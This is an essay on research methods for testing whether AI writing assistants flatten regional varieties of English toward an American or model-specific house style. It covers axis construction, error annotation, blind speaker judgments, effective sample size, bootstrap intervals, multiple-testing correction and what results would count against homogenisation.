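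A classifier can mislabel a model's own style as a national one. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, GPT-4o rewrote 400 of the older abstracts, 50 for each of eight backgrounds, and a classifier had to assign each to one of the eight. The published precision and recall imply that the number it labelled American rose from about 58 to 114, and the number it labelled Korean from about 47 to 86. GPT-4o is unlikely to have made the abstracts more Korean, so the rise in American labels may not show Americanisation either. More probably, its style resembled none of the eight groups closely, and the classifier had to pick one anyway. A "none of these" option would help. The study sensibly never let a model classify its own rewrites.

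A group's writing can become more alike even if each person keeps some of their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised text from a language model to suit their own style. The revised texts were 1.42 standard deviations more alike than the participants' unaided writing, but each person's revised text was still closer to their own unaided writing than to other people's. A test that checks only whether writers remain recognisable would not detect this convergence.

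Averaging several edits of the same draft also lowers variance by itself, so researchers should calculate variance separately for each run, using one edit per draft.

### Separating Americanisation from a house style

A plot with two axes can separate the two explanations. The horizontal axis measures how American a text is. If s is its raw score, such as the American share of its spellings and phrases, its position is

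$$x = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{Indian}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{American}} - \bar{s}_{\text{Indian}}}$$

where the two averages come from the unedited drafts. This puts the average Indian draft at 0 and the average American draft at 1.

The vertical axis measures a trait typical of neither group, such as the participial clauses that assistants favour ("reflecting a broader trend"). Zero is the average for the human drafts, and 1 is the average for emails that assistants write from scratch. The Indian originals are therefore at (0, 0) and the American originals at (1, 0). Suppose two models produce these results:

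| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Indian texts after editing | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.9) |
| American texts after editing | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.9) |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Distance from Indian edits to American originals | 0.32 | 1.08 |

The gap between the groups was 1 before editing, so both models made them more alike, B more than A. Model A moved the Indian texts most of the way to the American ones and hardly changed the American texts. Model B moved both groups to a third style, which made the American texts less American. Its Indian edits are slightly further from the American originals than the Indian drafts were. A researcher who measured only the gap might wrongly conclude that B Americanises more.

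The distances come from Pythagoras' theorem and depend on how the axes are scaled, so the coordinates are safer to interpret. A real model may well do both things at once, with Indian edits at, say, (0.8, 0.8) and American edits at (1.0, 0.8).

The horizontal axis needs to be checked by scoring the British drafts. If the score mostly counts the absence of phrases like "do the needful", British texts might also score 0.8, because British writers rarely use them. An Indian text that moved to 0.7 would then have lost its Indian phrases without becoming American. To measure Americanisation, the score should rely on forms that distinguish American English from both Indian and British English, such as "color" and "on the weekend". A separate count can track the loss of Indian phrases.

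The vertical axis should combine several traits, since any one of them could vary for other reasons. Besides participial clauses, it could include adverbial clauses and negations, which language models used more than human writers did in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026). The researcher should choose the traits using a separate set of texts and confirm that Indian and American writers use them about equally. To judge the size of a shift, the researcher can compare it with the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human writing, as in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025).

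Abdulhai and colleagues' essays looked more like model B's results. All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, into an area of the embedding plot that contained no human essays. But the researchers didn't sort the writers by variety of English, so the plot can't show whether Indian and American texts would end up close together there.

### Errors the model leaves behind

A model that returns every email unchanged would score perfectly on marker retention, variance and both axes. The test must therefore also count the real errors the model leaves uncorrected.

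Several educated speakers from the writer's country should mark the errors before any model sees the drafts. If all of them mark a form, it counts as an error. If they disagree, as they might about "discuss about", the researcher should report it separately. With invented numbers, three models might compare like this:

| | Changes nothing | Rewrites heavily | Edits carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left, out of 100 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
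| Acceptable regional phrases changed, out of 200 | 0 | 110 | 15 |
| New errors or changes of meaning | 0 | 12 | 1 |

The last row matters because a model can replace an error with a guess at what the writer meant. In Uluslu and colleagues' study, a Hindi speaker wrote that English "is known as across word" where it isn't the first language. The program that made only minimal corrections added some missing articles but left "across word" unchanged. GPT-4o mini wrote that English "is referred to as a foreign language", which is fluent but may not be what the writer meant. An error count alone would favour GPT-4o mini, although a good editor would have asked the writer what the phrase meant.

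### Asking speakers

People who use the variety at work, and preferably live where others use it too, should judge the edits. They should see the versions in random order, without knowing which is the original, which came from a model and which came from a human editor. They should not be the people who marked the errors, because anyone who has studied the draft will recognise it.

They should answer separate questions about correctness, voice and acceptability:

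- Is anything in this email wrong?
- Here are two other emails by the same person. Could that person have written this one?
- Would you send this email to the reader named at the top?

The answers can easily differ. A judge in Chennai might find "Please complete the task" correct and acceptable to send, but doubt that the writer of the other emails would have written it. *EnDive* (2025) had native speakers rate converted text for faithfulness, fluency and formality, but an edit could score well on all three without sounding like its writer.

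Researchers should also ask writers whether the text is in their own voice, because writers can be satisfied with text that sounds less like them. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote essays, some with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily said the essay was less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone.

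American judges could read the same emails and say how they interpret each request. If they understand "kindly send the revised quote" as well as the edited version, the edit wasn't needed for clarity.

### How certain the result is

Forty Indian writers with five emails each provide 200 drafts, but not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who writes "kindly" in one email probably writes it in the others. If there are n writers with m emails each, and ρ is the correlation between scores for the same writer's emails, the effective number of independent emails is

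$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If emails by the same writer have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 emails carry about as much information as 67 emails by different people. Running each email through the model ten times gives a better estimate of what the model does to that email, but adds no writers. The money would be better spent on more writers with one or two emails each.

A bootstrap handles this. The researcher draws 40 writers at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each writer's emails and edits together. They do the same for the Americans, then recalculate the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the gaps is a 95 per cent confidence interval.

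The choice of markers also adds uncertainty, because a different list of Indian phrases might give a different answer. Han drew 200 lists of equal length and scored the same outputs with each. When the lists contained only forms that the rules couldn't produce, the estimated recovery for one model ranged from about −191 to 10 per cent, partly because the calculation divided by a small difference. Positions on the horizontal axis are also calculated by dividing by the difference between Indian and American drafts, so they are unstable on any measure where the drafts barely differ.

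Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Three regional varieties, five requests, four models and six measures make 360 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 18 would be significant even if no model had any effect. The researcher should choose one main outcome before starting, such as the change in the Indian–American gap under the "more professional" request.

The Holm method can correct the rest. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/360, the next smallest with 0.05/359, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

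### What would count against homogenisation

The researcher should also decide beforehand what result would count against the claim. One useful measure is the ratio of the gap between groups after editing to the gap before. A ratio near 1 would count against the claim, because the groups stayed about as far apart. The ratio was 0.3 for model A and 0.2 for model B.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out homogenisation, because a small study can miss a large effect. If the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 1.4, the study is inconclusive. An interval from 0.95 to 1.05 is good evidence against homogenisation by that model under that request, provided that the variance within each country hasn't fallen and the model corrected most of the errors.

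Proofreading alone could also narrow the gap. Suppose human editors correct only the agreed errors and the ratio drops to 0.9. A model that also reaches 0.9 has made the texts more alike, but no more than correcting those errors would.

Each of the narrower claims could be false on its own. If Indian drafts lose their regional phrases but gain no American forms, the model is standardising them without Americanising them. If the ratio is already 0.4 after supervised fine-tuning and stays there after preference training, preference training didn't cause the convergence in this model. If judges in Pune and Lagos can't tell the edited emails from the writers' originals, the measured difference may not matter much to people who speak these Englishes.
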